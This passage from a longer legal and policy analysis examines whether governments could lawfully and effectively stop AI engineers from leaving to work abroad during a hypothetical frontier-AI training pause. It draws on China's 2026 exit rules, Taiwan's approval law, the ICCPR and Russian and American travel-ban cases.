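In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where they were based, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules, then barred them from leaving China but let them travel within it, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures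 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition* noted that the Financial Times had three sources for the summons and two for the ban. All were anonymous, but the report was specific enough for later events to confirm or contradict it.

Later events fit the report. In April the NDRC announced that the authorities had prohibited the sale and ordered the parties to undo it. RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (Beijing to lift travel ban on founders of AI company) cites an August report in the Financial Times that Beijing planned to lift the ban once the parties had undone the sale, and that Xiao had told his staff he would soon return to Singapore. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September, when Manus launched a new version of its product. In October a source told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both men.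 The same paper's December article *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) (how Manus slipped free after nearly a year in great-power rivalry) described Manus as settled in Singapore.

The ban lasted about half a year and ended once the company had met Beijing's main demand. Fortune (2026) noted that Beijing routinely bars people from leaving China while it investigates them. The ban seems to have worked as leverage over a company sale. It did not keep the founders' know-how in China permanently, since both men can travel again and Manus still runs its overseas business from Singapore.

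China could ban the founders from leaving only because they had returned when the NDRC summoned them. A Chinese engineer abroad who expects the same treatment can refuse to go back, but then can't visit family or look after property in China.

#### Approval at private companies

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI experts at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval for foreign trips (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). The agencies had already told some founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. China had long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. It was unusual to extend these restrictions to private companies and to choose people for their importance to the country as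 well as their seniority or employer.

Previously, some private-sector engineers had to tell the authorities about their travel plans but didn't necessarily need permission. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people the new rule covered, or how senior they were. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to requests for comment.

In September, Bloomberg reported that spouses, children and other direct relatives of certain AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's approval to travel, even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more names. It was unclear whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the earlier list. The ministry again did not respond.

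The rule on families makes the rule on experts more effective, because an executive whose spouse and children must stay in China is more likely to return from a conference, even if no official goes along.

Both reports of travel approval at private AI companies come from one news agency and rely on unnamed sources. No list or written order has become public, and no named person has described being refused a trip. The reports are good evidence that some prominent people need approval, but much weaker evidence about an ordinary engineer such as Chen, who may never have come to the government's attention.

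### What Order No. 841 allows

Unlike the approval lists, China's new rules on exit bans are public. Premier Li Qiang signed State Council Order No. 841 in July 2026, and its 19 articles took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the first seven in Chinese and English. Article 4 allows the authorities to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

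1. **Document or border offences.** The police have detained the person for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. Immigration authorities decide, and the ban lasts from six months to three years after the detention ends.
2. **Harmful conduct abroad.** The person has done something unlawful abroad that endangers national security and interests. A State Council department decides, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or another body has checked the facts. The ban lasts from six months to three years from the person's return to China.
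3. **Export-control violations.** The person has violated rules on export control, technology imports and exports, or similar matters, in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The commerce ministry or another State Council department decides. Article 4 sets no time limit.

The export-control ground matters most for AI engineers. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, observes that the regulation expressly links export-control violations to exit bans. The violation only has to be one that "may endanger" security, so the commerce ministry doesn't have to show any harm. Article 4 also doesn't require a court to establish the violation first. Because the ministry runs China's export controls, it can both find that an engineer broke them and forbid the engineer to leave.

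Such an exit ban has no time limit, so it could in principle last through a pause of ten or twenty years. No Chinese noncompete could last that long. International human rights law protects the right to leave one's country and allows only limited exceptions.

#### Notice and border questions

Under Article 6, the authority that decides on a ban must promptly notify the immigration service. It must also tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to challenge it. It may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". An engineer suspected of passing on AI technology might well fall within that exception. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*, reads the exception as allowing a person to learn of the ban only at the airport, but adds that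 real cases are needed to confirm this.

Article 3 has attracted less attention but could affect far more people. Travellers must give true and lawful reasons for their trips. Immigration officers may question them, ask for documents and electronic data, and refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. Officers could stop an engineer who says she is going on holiday but has a job contract on her phone, even if nobody has put her on a list or accused her of an export-control violation.

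#### Disagreement about the Order's breadth

Chinese officials present the Order as good administration. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) quotes Guo Yongliang, a professor at a police university, who says the Order gives travellers clearer ways to seek remedies. The written notice partly supports his claim, because a person who knows the reasons for a ban can dispute them. However, the national security exception is likely to apply most often in technology cases.

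Two analysts in Singapore stressed the breadth of the Order in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report published by The New Indian Express. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that the security and criminal activities it covers "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China used its powers. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the restrictions would send a message about leaks in sensitive fields. Chong mentioned Min Zin, an American analyst in Chinese custody, to show how widely China might restrict exit. Article 4 applies only to Chinese citizens, so we can infer little from his case about how ministries will use it. The wording of the export-control ground is better evidence for Chong's view.

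### Importance to the country as a reason

Song and Guan read the export-control ground more narrowly. They think it requires an actual violation, and that the authorities may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They also think the Order creates no new exit-approval system. If they are right, Chen's job at a frontier lab cannot by itself justify a ban on this ground.

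Bloomberg's sources, by contrast, described lists of people chosen for their importance, so a person on a list may not have violated anything. The two accounts are compatible because Song and Guan describe when a ministry may impose an exit ban under the Order, while Bloomberg described a separate requirement to ask for approval before travelling. The Order gives listed people little protection because that requirement isn't based on it.

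The government also has an older power that doesn't depend on a violation. Song and Guan cite Article 12(5) of the 2012 law as the existing basis for exit restrictions. It lets a State Council department bar citizens from leaving the country if they may endanger national security and interests. A ministry that considered Chen's know-how vital could try to use this power without accusing him of anything, and Song and Guan's limit on the export-control ground would not help him in that case.

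Their practical advice is much more cautious than their reading of the law. They suggest that key technical staff in AI and similar fields check before a trip whether their knowledge falls under any control, and keep a record of the check. They also advise companies to review the plans of employees who intend to join a competitor abroad. Companies that follow this advice will examine their engineers' travel even when no official asks them to.

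### Cases and new export rules since September

Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, looked for implementing rules and actual cases but had found neither by 6 November. Secret bans may still exist, since the authorities can withhold notice and people who are banned have good reasons to keep quiet. So far, the main evidence of what the Order allows is its wording.

The export rules that an engineer could violate are changing faster. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft would ban exports of six and require a licence for the other 17. It covers a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers set during training), or meets a test of world-leading ability. Core technology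 includes the model's weights, source code, architecture designs and methods of optimising training, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

The Chinese draft has the same computing threshold as the American entry that BIS rescinded in November, but the American entry controlled only model weights. The draft would not cover technology already in the public domain, however, and the ministry says most AI technology could still leave the country freely.

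The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). They must register when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The listed cases cover licensing a model's weights for use abroad, but not an engineer's move to a foreign employer.

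Another rule applies to companies that send experts abroad. The State Council's regulations on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, bar investors from moving prohibited technology abroad by sending staff or giving technical guidance, according to a legal commentary cited by Hamamoto. This resembles a technical-assistance control, but it applies to investors, and an engineer who simply accepts a foreign job is not making an investment.

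### Taiwan's approval rule

Taiwan also requires some technology experts to get approval before they travel, but only to mainland China. It amended the law on relations with the mainland in 2022 to cover people who work on "national core key technologies" with government commissions, subsidies or investment above a set level. A committee of the interior ministry, security agencies and other departments reviews each application. The requirement normally continues for three years after the person leaves the job or the funding ends, and an unauthorised trip can bring a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (very roughly $60,000 to $300,000).

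Taiwan's government publishes its list of technologies. The first version, from December 2023, had 22 entries, including methods of making chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller. An engineer can therefore look up the technology, the destination, the penalty and the time limit before accepting a job. People on China's approval lists are reportedly told that the rule applies to them, but the public does not know the criteria or how long a name stays on a list.

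Taiwan's rule is narrower as a result. It does not cover engineers whose employers pay for all the research, which exempts much of a rich chip company's work. Even if the rule had existed when Liang Mong-song left TSMC in 2009 and had covered his work there, it probably would not have stopped him from joining SMIC on the mainland in 2017, because the three-year restriction would have ended in 2012. The rule can also be hard to enforce when someone flies to Tokyo and buys a separate ticket to Shanghai.

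Hamamoto compares China with the United States and Japan and concludes that, of the three, only China controls the departure of people who hold technology. Taiwan shows that a democracy can also require technology experts to get permission to travel, at least when the destination is a rival that claims its territory. It is less clear how many democracies would require permission for trips to a friendly country that had merely not joined a pause on AI training.

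### Chen's job offer under the present rules

Suppose that Chen accepts the offer from Bangalore today, before any pause. What happens depends mainly on whether the government has listed him.

A researcher at a Hangzhou lab who is on the government agencies' travel-restriction list must ask permission for every trip, and a request to move abroad would probably fail. Resigning from the lab might not help, because the agencies reportedly list people for their own importance rather than their employer's. Nobody has published a rule for removing names from the list.

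If it has not, he can buy a ticket. Article 3 still allows border officers to stop him if he makes a false statement. Taking a job abroad is not in itself an export-control violation, so the export-control ground would apply only if he had already passed on controlled technology or was carrying it out of the country. His former lab could still enforce his noncompete, as far as Chinese courts could reach him.

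Once in Bangalore, Chen might explain his old lab's unpublished training recipe to his new colleagues. He would need a licence to do that if the October draft became law and covered the recipe. As with Bo, it would be hard to tell the lab's technology from Chen's general skill. In China, though, a ministry makes that judgment when it orders an exit ban, and Chen would have to challenge it afterwards. If he came home for the New Year, he might be barred from leaving again. The Indian lab would then lose an employee, but it would already have the recipe.

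### What would change if China joined a pause

China built these controls for a technological contest with the United States. The 2025 warnings covered travel to the United States and allied countries, and Bloomberg described the later travel approvals as a way to protect Chinese technology and catch up with the United States. In the hypothetical pause, the United States is a partner, and the main destination of concern is India.

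An approval system for a pause would therefore have to treat some trips in the opposite way. If American officials want to interview Chen in San Francisco about his former work, as the 2025 treaty draft provides, China should let him travel, but it should refuse to let him move to Bangalore. Officials could base approval on the destination, as Taiwan does, but they would then have to deal with people who travel onwards from a permitted country. Participating states could help by telling one another when a listed engineer buys an onward ticket.

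A pause would also require different people on the lists. The lists now reportedly include founders and heads of strategically important companies, some of whom may never have trained a model. People who can run a training project would matter more, including engineers with no public profile. China's government could manage a list of the 544 contributors to the DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi papers, even with their families included, but the contributors probably far outnumber the industry's most prominent figures.

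The export rules would need to cover smaller models, because the October draft's computing threshold is far above the ceiling in the treaty draft. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would be illegal under the treaty, but an engineer might lawfully take the unpublished methods for training it to a non-participating state, unless the model met one of the catalogue's other tests. The public-domain exclusion would also be as serious a gap as it is in the American rules.

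China could make most of these changes quickly. The State Council can amend its own orders without the legislature, and the phrase "industrial or technological security" may already be broad enough to cover a pause. A commerce ministry spokesperson also said that the controls in the October draft should keep AI under human control and promote international governance of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). These aims go beyond commercial rivalry. They may be convenient reasons for protecting an industry, but they would make it easier for Beijing to present a pause as a continuation of its current policy.

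A harder problem is that other participating states would have to trust decisions they can't see, since China publishes neither the names on its approval lists nor the number of trips it refuses. If Beijing wanted to get around the pause, it could approve travel for Chen and fifty colleagues to join a lab in a friendly non-participating state, and Washington might learn of it only when the lab released a model. But if China had honestly stopped training, it would have a strong interest in preventing others from overtaking it, so it would probably want to keep Chen at home even without pressure from its partners.

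Participating states could add a term to the treaty draft that requires them to report each AI expert who leaves for a non-participating state and to name the new employer. China would then have to tell the United States who its most valuable AI engineers are and where they go. Beijing's travel controls reportedly exist in part to keep that kind of information from the Americans, so this might be one of the hardest terms to negotiate.

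## The right to leave a country and to choose one's work

The travel controls that China reportedly applies to AI experts would be hard to defend under the main treaty on the right to leave a country, but China has never ratified it. The United States and the United Kingdom have ratified it, so if either wanted to stop engineers from leaving the country during a training pause, it would have to pass tests very close to those that Russia failed in three cases about people who knew military and space secrets.

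### Article 12 and its exceptions

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that "Everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own." The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, interpreted this right in its *General Comment No. 27* (1999). The right covers holidays as well as emigration, and states may not make it depend on the purpose or length of the trip. People may choose where to go, as long as the other country will admit them, and they have a right to the passport they need. Foreigners have the right too, so the United States owes a foreign AI expert the same freedom to leave as an American one.

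A government may restrict the right only to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others. It must also satisfy three tests:

- **Legality:** A law has to set out precise criteria for the restriction and may not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Necessity:** The government has to need the restriction for one of the permitted purposes. Being useful is not enough.
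- **Proportionality:** The restriction has to be capable of achieving its purpose, it has to be the least intrusive measure that might do so, and the burden on the person may not be out of proportion to the interest at stake.

The restriction must also respect the covenant's other rights and may not discriminate, for example by national origin. An approval system with unpublished criteria, as China reportedly has, would probably fail the legality test. The Committee is also concerned about requirements to provide a supporting statement from an employer or an exact description of the route. A duty to ask permission can therefore breach Article 12 even if officials usually grant it.

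In one of the Committee's own examples, a government may not keep people in the country "merely on the ground" that they hold state secrets. The Committee also called special exit rules for holders of state secrets incompatible with Article 12, in its *Concluding Observations* on a country that planned to keep the Soviet system of internal residence permits. The word "merely" leaves room to stop someone on further evidence, such as a plan to sell the secrets. But Ana's know-how isn't even classified, so on the Committee's reading it could not by itself justify keeping her in the United States.

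Article 4 of the covenant lets a government suspend the right to leave during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires. A government might try this in the first weeks of a pause, but a suspension lasting ten or twenty years would be much harder to defend.

Which states have accepted these duties depends on the treaty.

| Treaty | United States | China | United Kingdom |
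|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on civil and political rights (leaving a country) | Ratified 1992 | Signed 1998, never ratified | Ratified 1976 |
| Covenant on economic, social and cultural rights (choosing one's work) | Signed 1977, never ratified | Ratified 2001 | Ratified 1976 |
| Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights (leaving a country) | Not eligible | Not eligible | Signed 1963, never ratified |

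The United States has ratified only the covenant that protects the right to leave, and China only the one that protects the right to work. A state that has signed a treaty without ratifying it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but is not yet bound by its terms. Enforcement is weak even where a state has ratified. None of the three countries lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. An engineer also can't rely directly on the civil and political covenant in an American court, because the Senate approved it on the understanding that this would require further legislation.

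### Russia's bans on people who knew secrets

The European Court of Human Rights has applied Protocol No. 4, which has nearly identical wording, to Russians who knew state secrets. Russians need a separate passport for most foreign travel. Russian law let the authorities refuse one for up to five years after a person last had access to top-secret information, and a commission could extend this to ten years.

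Arkadiy Bartik joined Raduga, a state corporation that developed rockets and space equipment, in 1977 and resigned in August 1996. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit him. The authorities refused to issue one until 2001 because his workbooks, which he had already handed in, had contained extracts from top-secret documents. Counting his years at Raduga, he could not travel abroad for 24 years. He received a passport in October 2001 and later settled in the United States.

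In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the travel ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim, but found a violation because nothing linked the ban to protecting secrets. The Soviet Union had combined its travel bans with censorship of letters and a ban on unsupervised contact with foreigners. Once Russia had given up those controls, Bartik could have passed on secrets without leaving Moscow. The Russian courts had asked only whether the information was still sensitive, not whether a less restrictive measure would be enough.

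Russia argued that the case of Sergey Soltysyak was different. He was an army officer at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan and knew the results of rocket tests. In his contract he had accepted a travel restriction of up to five years, and he received a 20 percent pay rise for working with secrets. When he retired in 2004, the authorities suspended his right to travel until August 2009, about eight months longer than the contract allowed. The government said that spies or terrorists might abduct him abroad. In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights called this "mere conjecture", since nobody had assessed the risk to him in particular. His contract and military status did not change the result, because he could have passed on what he knew without travelling.

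Ten more men won their case at the European Court of Human Rights in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018). One had worked for a bureau that designed air-defence weapons, and the others had served in the army or the security service. Their travel bans lasted three to five years after they left their jobs. The secret in one man's case was a criminal file about a theft of property inside Russia.

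The ban did the most harm to Igor Boldyrev, an only son whose elderly parents lived in Estonia. He visited them more than ten times while he was in the army, but after he left the service, the authorities refused him a passport until 2012. His mother died in 2009, and he could not attend her funeral. A Moscow court held that his parents' poor health was "of no legal significance".

The European Court also thought it odd that the men had been freest to travel when their secrets were newest. Gennadiy Berkovich's employer had sent him to France, China and Greece, then kept his passport when he left the job. By 2018 Russia was the only one of the Council of Europe's 47 member states that barred people from private travel because they knew state secrets. When it joined in 1996, it had promised to end the practice. It continued after this judgment. In April 2019, according to the Court, a Russian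 commission upheld a ban on another man's travel that ran until July 2023. Russia stopped being a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

#### Would the same reasoning protect AI engineers?

The right to leave a country under Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights would protect AI experts less fully than it protected the applicant in Bartik v. Russia. Britain has not ratified the protocol, so the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on it do not bind Britain, although a British court could still find their reasoning persuasive. The Court also gave weight to the absence of similar bans in other member states, which would change if several European states adopted one as part of a pause in AI development.

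Bartik could have sent his secrets in a letter, but much of an engineer's know-how is hard to pass on that way. A lab in Bangalore could learn something from an engineer by video call, but it would probably learn more if she spent a year in its office fixing failed training runs. A government might therefore be able to show the link between travel and harm that Russia couldn't show in Bartik's case. But it would have to show it for each person, and the link would be weaker for anyone who could do most of the job remotely. If the government then monitored engineers' calls and foreign contacts to stop remote work, it would bring back some of the Soviet controls that had once made the travel ban effective.

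### What the American passport cases leave open

American courts have dealt with similar questions in passport cases. Since 1978 it has generally been illegal for a US citizen to leave the country without a valid passport, even in peacetime, so denying someone a passport can amount to a ban on leaving.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) was the first of the main cases. The State Department had refused a passport to the painter Rockwell Kent, who wanted to visit England and attend a peace meeting in Helsinki. The department considered him a Communist, and he would not sign an affidavit about party membership. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations. The Court did not decide how far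 Congress could restrict travel.

On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles*, which looks much more like Ana's case. A physicist who had worked on several federal projects wanted to take a research post at the Tata Institute in Bombay. The State Department denied him a passport in 1954, citing his links to Communists and to people suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring. Four years later the Court overturned the refusal because it rested on his associations. Nobody had argued that his knowledge of physics was reason enough to keep him at home, so the Court did not have to decide whether it was.

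In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an act of Congress that made it a crime for a member of a registered Communist organisation to apply for a passport. The Court objected that the law treated all members as dangerous, regardless of what they knew, what they did, or why they were travelling. A member who wanted to visit a relative in Ireland or read rare manuscripts in Oxford would have broken the law by applying. The Court held that Congress had "less drastic" ways to protect national security.

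The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had travelled from country to country exposing people as agents of the CIA. Attackers had killed or shot at some of the people he and his associates identified. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979, while he was living in West Germany. The Court upheld the revocation and described freedom to travel abroad as "subordinate to national security and foreign policy considerations". It said the earlier cases had involved only beliefs and associations, whereas this one involved Agee's conduct. It also held that the government did not have to offer him a hearing before revoking the passport, as long as it gave its reasons and offered a prompt hearing afterwards.

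A law that stopped all former frontier engineers from leaving would resemble the one in *Aptheker*, since it would block family visits as well as job moves. The resemblance isn't exact, because *Aptheker* was partly about freedom of association, and an engineer's former job is not a political belief. Stopping one engineer who had signed a contract to train a forbidden model would be closer to *Agee*. But the engineer would only have accepted a job, while Agee had already named hundreds of people and had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that he was causing serious damage.

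There is some older support for restricting travel because of what a person knows. In *Agee*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress passed a 1918 travel law mainly because it feared that "renegade Americans" would carry military information abroad, but that law was a wartime measure. *Kent* suggests a safer route, since the Court accepted there that the State Department had long refused passports to people engaged in illegal conduct. If Congress first made unlicensed frontier work abroad a crime, the government could refuse Ana a passport on evidence that she was about to commit that crime.

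The US government can't revoke Bo's passport, because China issued it. But an old American regulation, section 215.3 of Title 8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials stop a foreigner from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use the person's scientific or technical training against American or allied defences. The regulation would be difficult to use against someone moving to India, which is not an enemy.

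### The right to choose one's work

A ban on frontier work abroad would still let Ana leave the country, but it would limit the work she could do after she left. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to the opportunity to earn a living by work they freely choose or accept. Article 4 allows states to limit this right only by law, only in ways compatible with the nature of the right, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

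Article 6 does not give anyone a right to a particular job. Governments forbid everyone from doing some work, such as making nerve gas, and require a license for other work, such as surgery. A general ban on frontier training therefore seems compatible with Article 6, particularly if engineers may still use their skills on medical models or safety research. A ban on all machine-learning work would be much harder to defend, because it could end an engineer's career to prevent one kind of project.

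The United States has not ratified this covenant, and American courts usually uphold limits on economic activity if the legislature had a rational basis for them. Ana would therefore have a stronger legal case against an order not to leave than against an order not to take the job. Chen's position is the opposite on paper, because China has ratified the covenant on work but not the one on leaving. In practice this would help him little, because he could not complain to an international body and would have to persuade Chinese officials or courts.

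### The argument for restriction

A supporter of holding engineers back could argue as follows:

1. A frontier model trained outside the pause could cause grave harm, possibly to all of humanity.
2. An idled engineer who joined a lab outside the pause would make that harm more likely.
3. No milder measure would prevent this.
4. The engineer would bear only a fair share of the cost of preventing it.
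5. A participating state may therefore stop the engineer from leaving.

#### How grave is the harm?

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival, and a state that stays outside the pause may sincerely think the benefits outweigh the risk. A participating government's one good answer would be that it had given up a great deal by closing its own frontier projects, and so evidently believed in the danger.

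However, the size of the harm isn't enough to justify a restriction. If even a small chance of human extinction justified any restriction that might reduce it, a government could intern every engineer in the country. The tests in Article 12 exist partly to prevent such reasoning. In *Aptheker*, the Supreme Court called the government's power to protect national security "obvious and unarguable" but still struck down the law.

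#### Would this engineer add to it?

Not every idled engineer who left would add to the harm. Dev, for example, may go to India to look after his parents and never train another model. A rule that treats every departing engineer as a future frontier developer therefore has the flaw the Court found in *Aptheker*.

The engineer could also object that the foreign lab would hire somebody else. This objection is weaker, because everyone on a team of 200 could say the same, and together they could train the model. A state can reasonably forbid small contributions to a large harm, as it does with pollution. But the smaller one person's contribution, the less the state can justify taking from that person.

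#### Would something milder work?

The claim that a government needs to restrict engineers' movement is the most doubtful part of the argument. The Human Rights Committee requires the least intrusive measure that might achieve the result, so a government would have to explain why no milder measure would be enough. It could offer engineers other work, require a licence for frontier jobs abroad, make them report new employers, or threaten the property they leave behind. It could also try to keep chips from the foreign lab, which would not restrict any engineer's movement.

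The best reply comes from *Agee*. Agee suggested that the government just get a court order enforcing his secrecy agreement, but he conceded that nobody could enforce it outside the United States. The Supreme Court concluded that restricting his travel was the only way left to limit the harm, even if it might not prevent all of it. The same is true of Ana, because her government can't make her stop once she is in Bangalore. This is a strong reason to keep someone who is about to break the law from leaving, but it doesn't justify keeping people who have shown no sign of doing so.

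#### Is the burden fair?

Idled engineers would lose their freedom without having done anything wrong, because they had become good at work that was legal and well paid when they did it. Governments sometimes place heavy burdens on a few people for everyone's benefit, but quarantine usually lasts weeks and conscription a year or two. The European Court called Bartik's five years a considerable time. A twenty-year pause would last four times as long and could take up most of an engineer's career. If a ban of that length applied to all 5,000 or so frontier engineers, they would spend a total of about 100,000 years confined to one country, not counting their families.

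Compensating people for these restrictions would help. The men in *Berkovich* received extra pay while they handled secrets but nothing after they left, and the European Court counted this against Russia. But even a full salary, which employers pay during garden leave, would not make up for being unable to visit a dying parent.

Given these objections, the argument does not justify keeping a whole profession in the country, but it does support narrower restrictions. A state may forbid people to do frontier training outside the pause. It may also stop a particular person at the border if it has good evidence that she is leaving to do such training and that nothing milder would work.

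### Do skilled citizens owe it to their country to stay?

Philosophers have had a related debate about whether poor countries may restrict the emigration of doctors, nurses and other professionals. Gillian Brock and Michael Blake take opposite sides in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015).

Brock argues that a poor country may sometimes require its graduates to work there for a short period, or tax them after they leave. For this to be justified, she says, the government must be legitimate and must be making a serious effort to meet its people's needs. It must have spent scarce public money on the graduates' training, and their departure must make it harder to provide essential services. The demands must be modest, and people should know about them in advance. Under these conditions, she thinks, graduates owe something to the fellow citizens who paid for their education and would suffer from their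 departure.

Blake replies that a state's right to coerce people comes from its relationship with those who live under its authority. People who leave end that relationship, and the state may not force them to continue it just because others would benefit from their work. A doctor might act badly by leaving a village without medical care, but in Blake's view it doesn't follow that the state may keep her there.

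Brock's argument applies only weakly to idled engineers. The United States isn't short of essential services, and it doesn't need Ana's work on frontier models, since it has forbidden that work. A private company paid for most of her experience. Bo may have gone to school and university in China, so he might owe the United States very little for his education. Even if both owed a debt, Brock's modest period of service would end long before a twenty-year pause did.

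A better basis for restricting engineers is a duty not to help cause serious harm to other people, which is usually stronger than a duty to serve one's compatriots. It doesn't depend on who paid for an engineer's education, and it would protect people in India as much as people in California. But it would also apply to engineers who have always lived in Bangalore, whom the United States has no authority to restrict. A duty owed to everyone doesn't explain why Ana's government in particular may enforce it against her.

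Blake's objection applies more easily, but mainly to an exit ban, which forces Ana to go on living under a government she wants to leave. A ban on certain work abroad doesn't force her to stay, but it still applies to her after she leaves. If she became an Indian citizen, Blake's reasoning would suggest that American control over her job should end. Stopping her from doing that work during a pause would then depend on India or on an agreement among states.

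### Hard cases

#### A condition accepted at hiring

In *Berkovich*, the Russian government argued that the applicants had given up their right to travel by signing contracts that restricted it. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because the contracts were standard forms that the applicants could not negotiate. It added that even real consent would not have justified a travel ban with no link to its purpose.

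A frontier engineer with several job offers has more bargaining power than a Russian army officer. Her consent would count for more if the contract stated exactly how long the restriction would last and provided for pay throughout. *Snepp* suggests that American courts would take such a promise seriously, at least where it concerned secrets and money, but I would not count on them to enforce a promise never to leave the country.

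A restriction imposed after an engineer has taken the job is harder to justify, because the engineer had no chance to avoid it by choosing another career. The European Court of Human Rights counted it against Russia that Bartik's last written undertaking, from 1994, did not mention travel. Nearly everyone whom a pause would leave without work is already in the job, so governments could rely on advance consent only for people hired later.

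#### A ban on one kind of work

If the United States forbade Ana to train frontier models abroad but let her leave, it would restrict much less of her life than a ban on leaving would. She could still marry in Bangalore, teach there or build software for hospitals. The difference between the two bans shrinks when officials enforce the work ban at the airport. Under Article 12, the freedom to leave may not depend on the traveller's purpose, so a general practice of questioning engineers about their plans would need the same justification as any other limit on leaving.

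Revoking the passport of someone already abroad would raise the same issue, since a citizen without a passport may be unable to go anywhere except home. The UN Human Rights Committee held that Uruguay violated the right to leave by refusing a passport to Sophie Vidal Martins, a citizen who lived abroad. *Agee* would allow the United States to revoke a passport where serious damage was likely, but this would be a severe penalty for taking a job, and Ana might respond by seeking Indian citizenship.

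#### An engineer fleeing persecution

Now suppose Chen belongs to a banned religious group and fears arrest. A person generally has to be outside their own country to qualify as a refugee, so an exit ban could prevent him from getting refugee protection. His government would also be the wrong judge of his claim, because it would be deciding whether its own officials were persecuting him.

The purpose of the pause requires only that he not train frontier models outside the participating states, so he doesn't have to stay in China. Britain or the United States could give him asylum and apply the same work ban to him as to its own engineers. The case is much harder if only a non-participating state will take him. I think he should still be allowed to go, because he is in immediate danger and the harm he might do is uncertain. The participating states would have good reason to guarantee engineers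 asylum in advance so that they don't face that choice.

#### A spouse who knows nothing secret

Chen's wife teaches music and has never seen his code. Under a rule like the one China reportedly applies to some experts' families, his work alone would mean she needed approval to travel. If knowing state secrets is not enough to justify stopping someone from leaving, being married to someone who knows them is not enough either. The Human Rights Committee also lists restrictions on family members travelling together among the practices that concern it.

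Russia has pressured families less directly. The Moscow Times' *Russians With Relatives Living Abroad Could Lose Access to State Secrets* (2015) describes the case of Sergei Pushkin, an officer whose son was studying abroad. Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that officials could lose their clearance if close relatives spent more than six months a year outside the country, reasoning that access to state secrets is a privilege rather than a right. The son remained free to study abroad, although he may have felt that he was ending his father's career. Chen's wife, by contrast, would lose her own freedom to travel, and she could not regain it by changing her own behavior.

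## Whether the controls would keep engineers from non-participating states

Even a restriction that respects engineers' rights is pointless if they can easily get around it. Under current law, Ana and Bo could start work in Bangalore within days of resigning, and Dev could start within about six months. The table shows how the controls in force today apply to each of the four engineers. It omits the deemed-export rule because a lab can't withhold methods the engineers already know.

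| | Ana (US citizen, San Francisco) | Bo (Chinese citizen, San Francisco) | Chen (Chinese citizen, Hangzhou) | Dev (Indian citizen, London) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to help a foreign lab | Binds her everywhere, but omits ordinary model training | Has the same gap, and ends when he leaves the country | Not needed for a job; a draft rule would cover passing on some methods | Britain has no hold through citizenship once he leaves |
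| Clearance duties | Probably none | Not eligible | Only if he knows state secrets | Probably none |
| Noncompete clause | Void in California | Void in California | Up to two years, if the lab pays | About six months including notice, unless the lab waives it |
| Permission to leave | Not needed | Not needed, but China could keep him if he visited | Needed if officials have listed him | Not needed |
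| Start in Bangalore after resigning on 1 March, visas aside | March | March | March, up to two years later, or never | 1 September |

Governments could close many of these gaps with new laws. The argument that the controls would then work has six premises:

1. Governments can identify the people who matter before they go.
2. Some control binds each of them.
3. The control still binds them abroad.
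4. Every participating state applies it.
5. Know-how travels mainly with people.
6. Those who get through are too few, or too short of chips, to matter.

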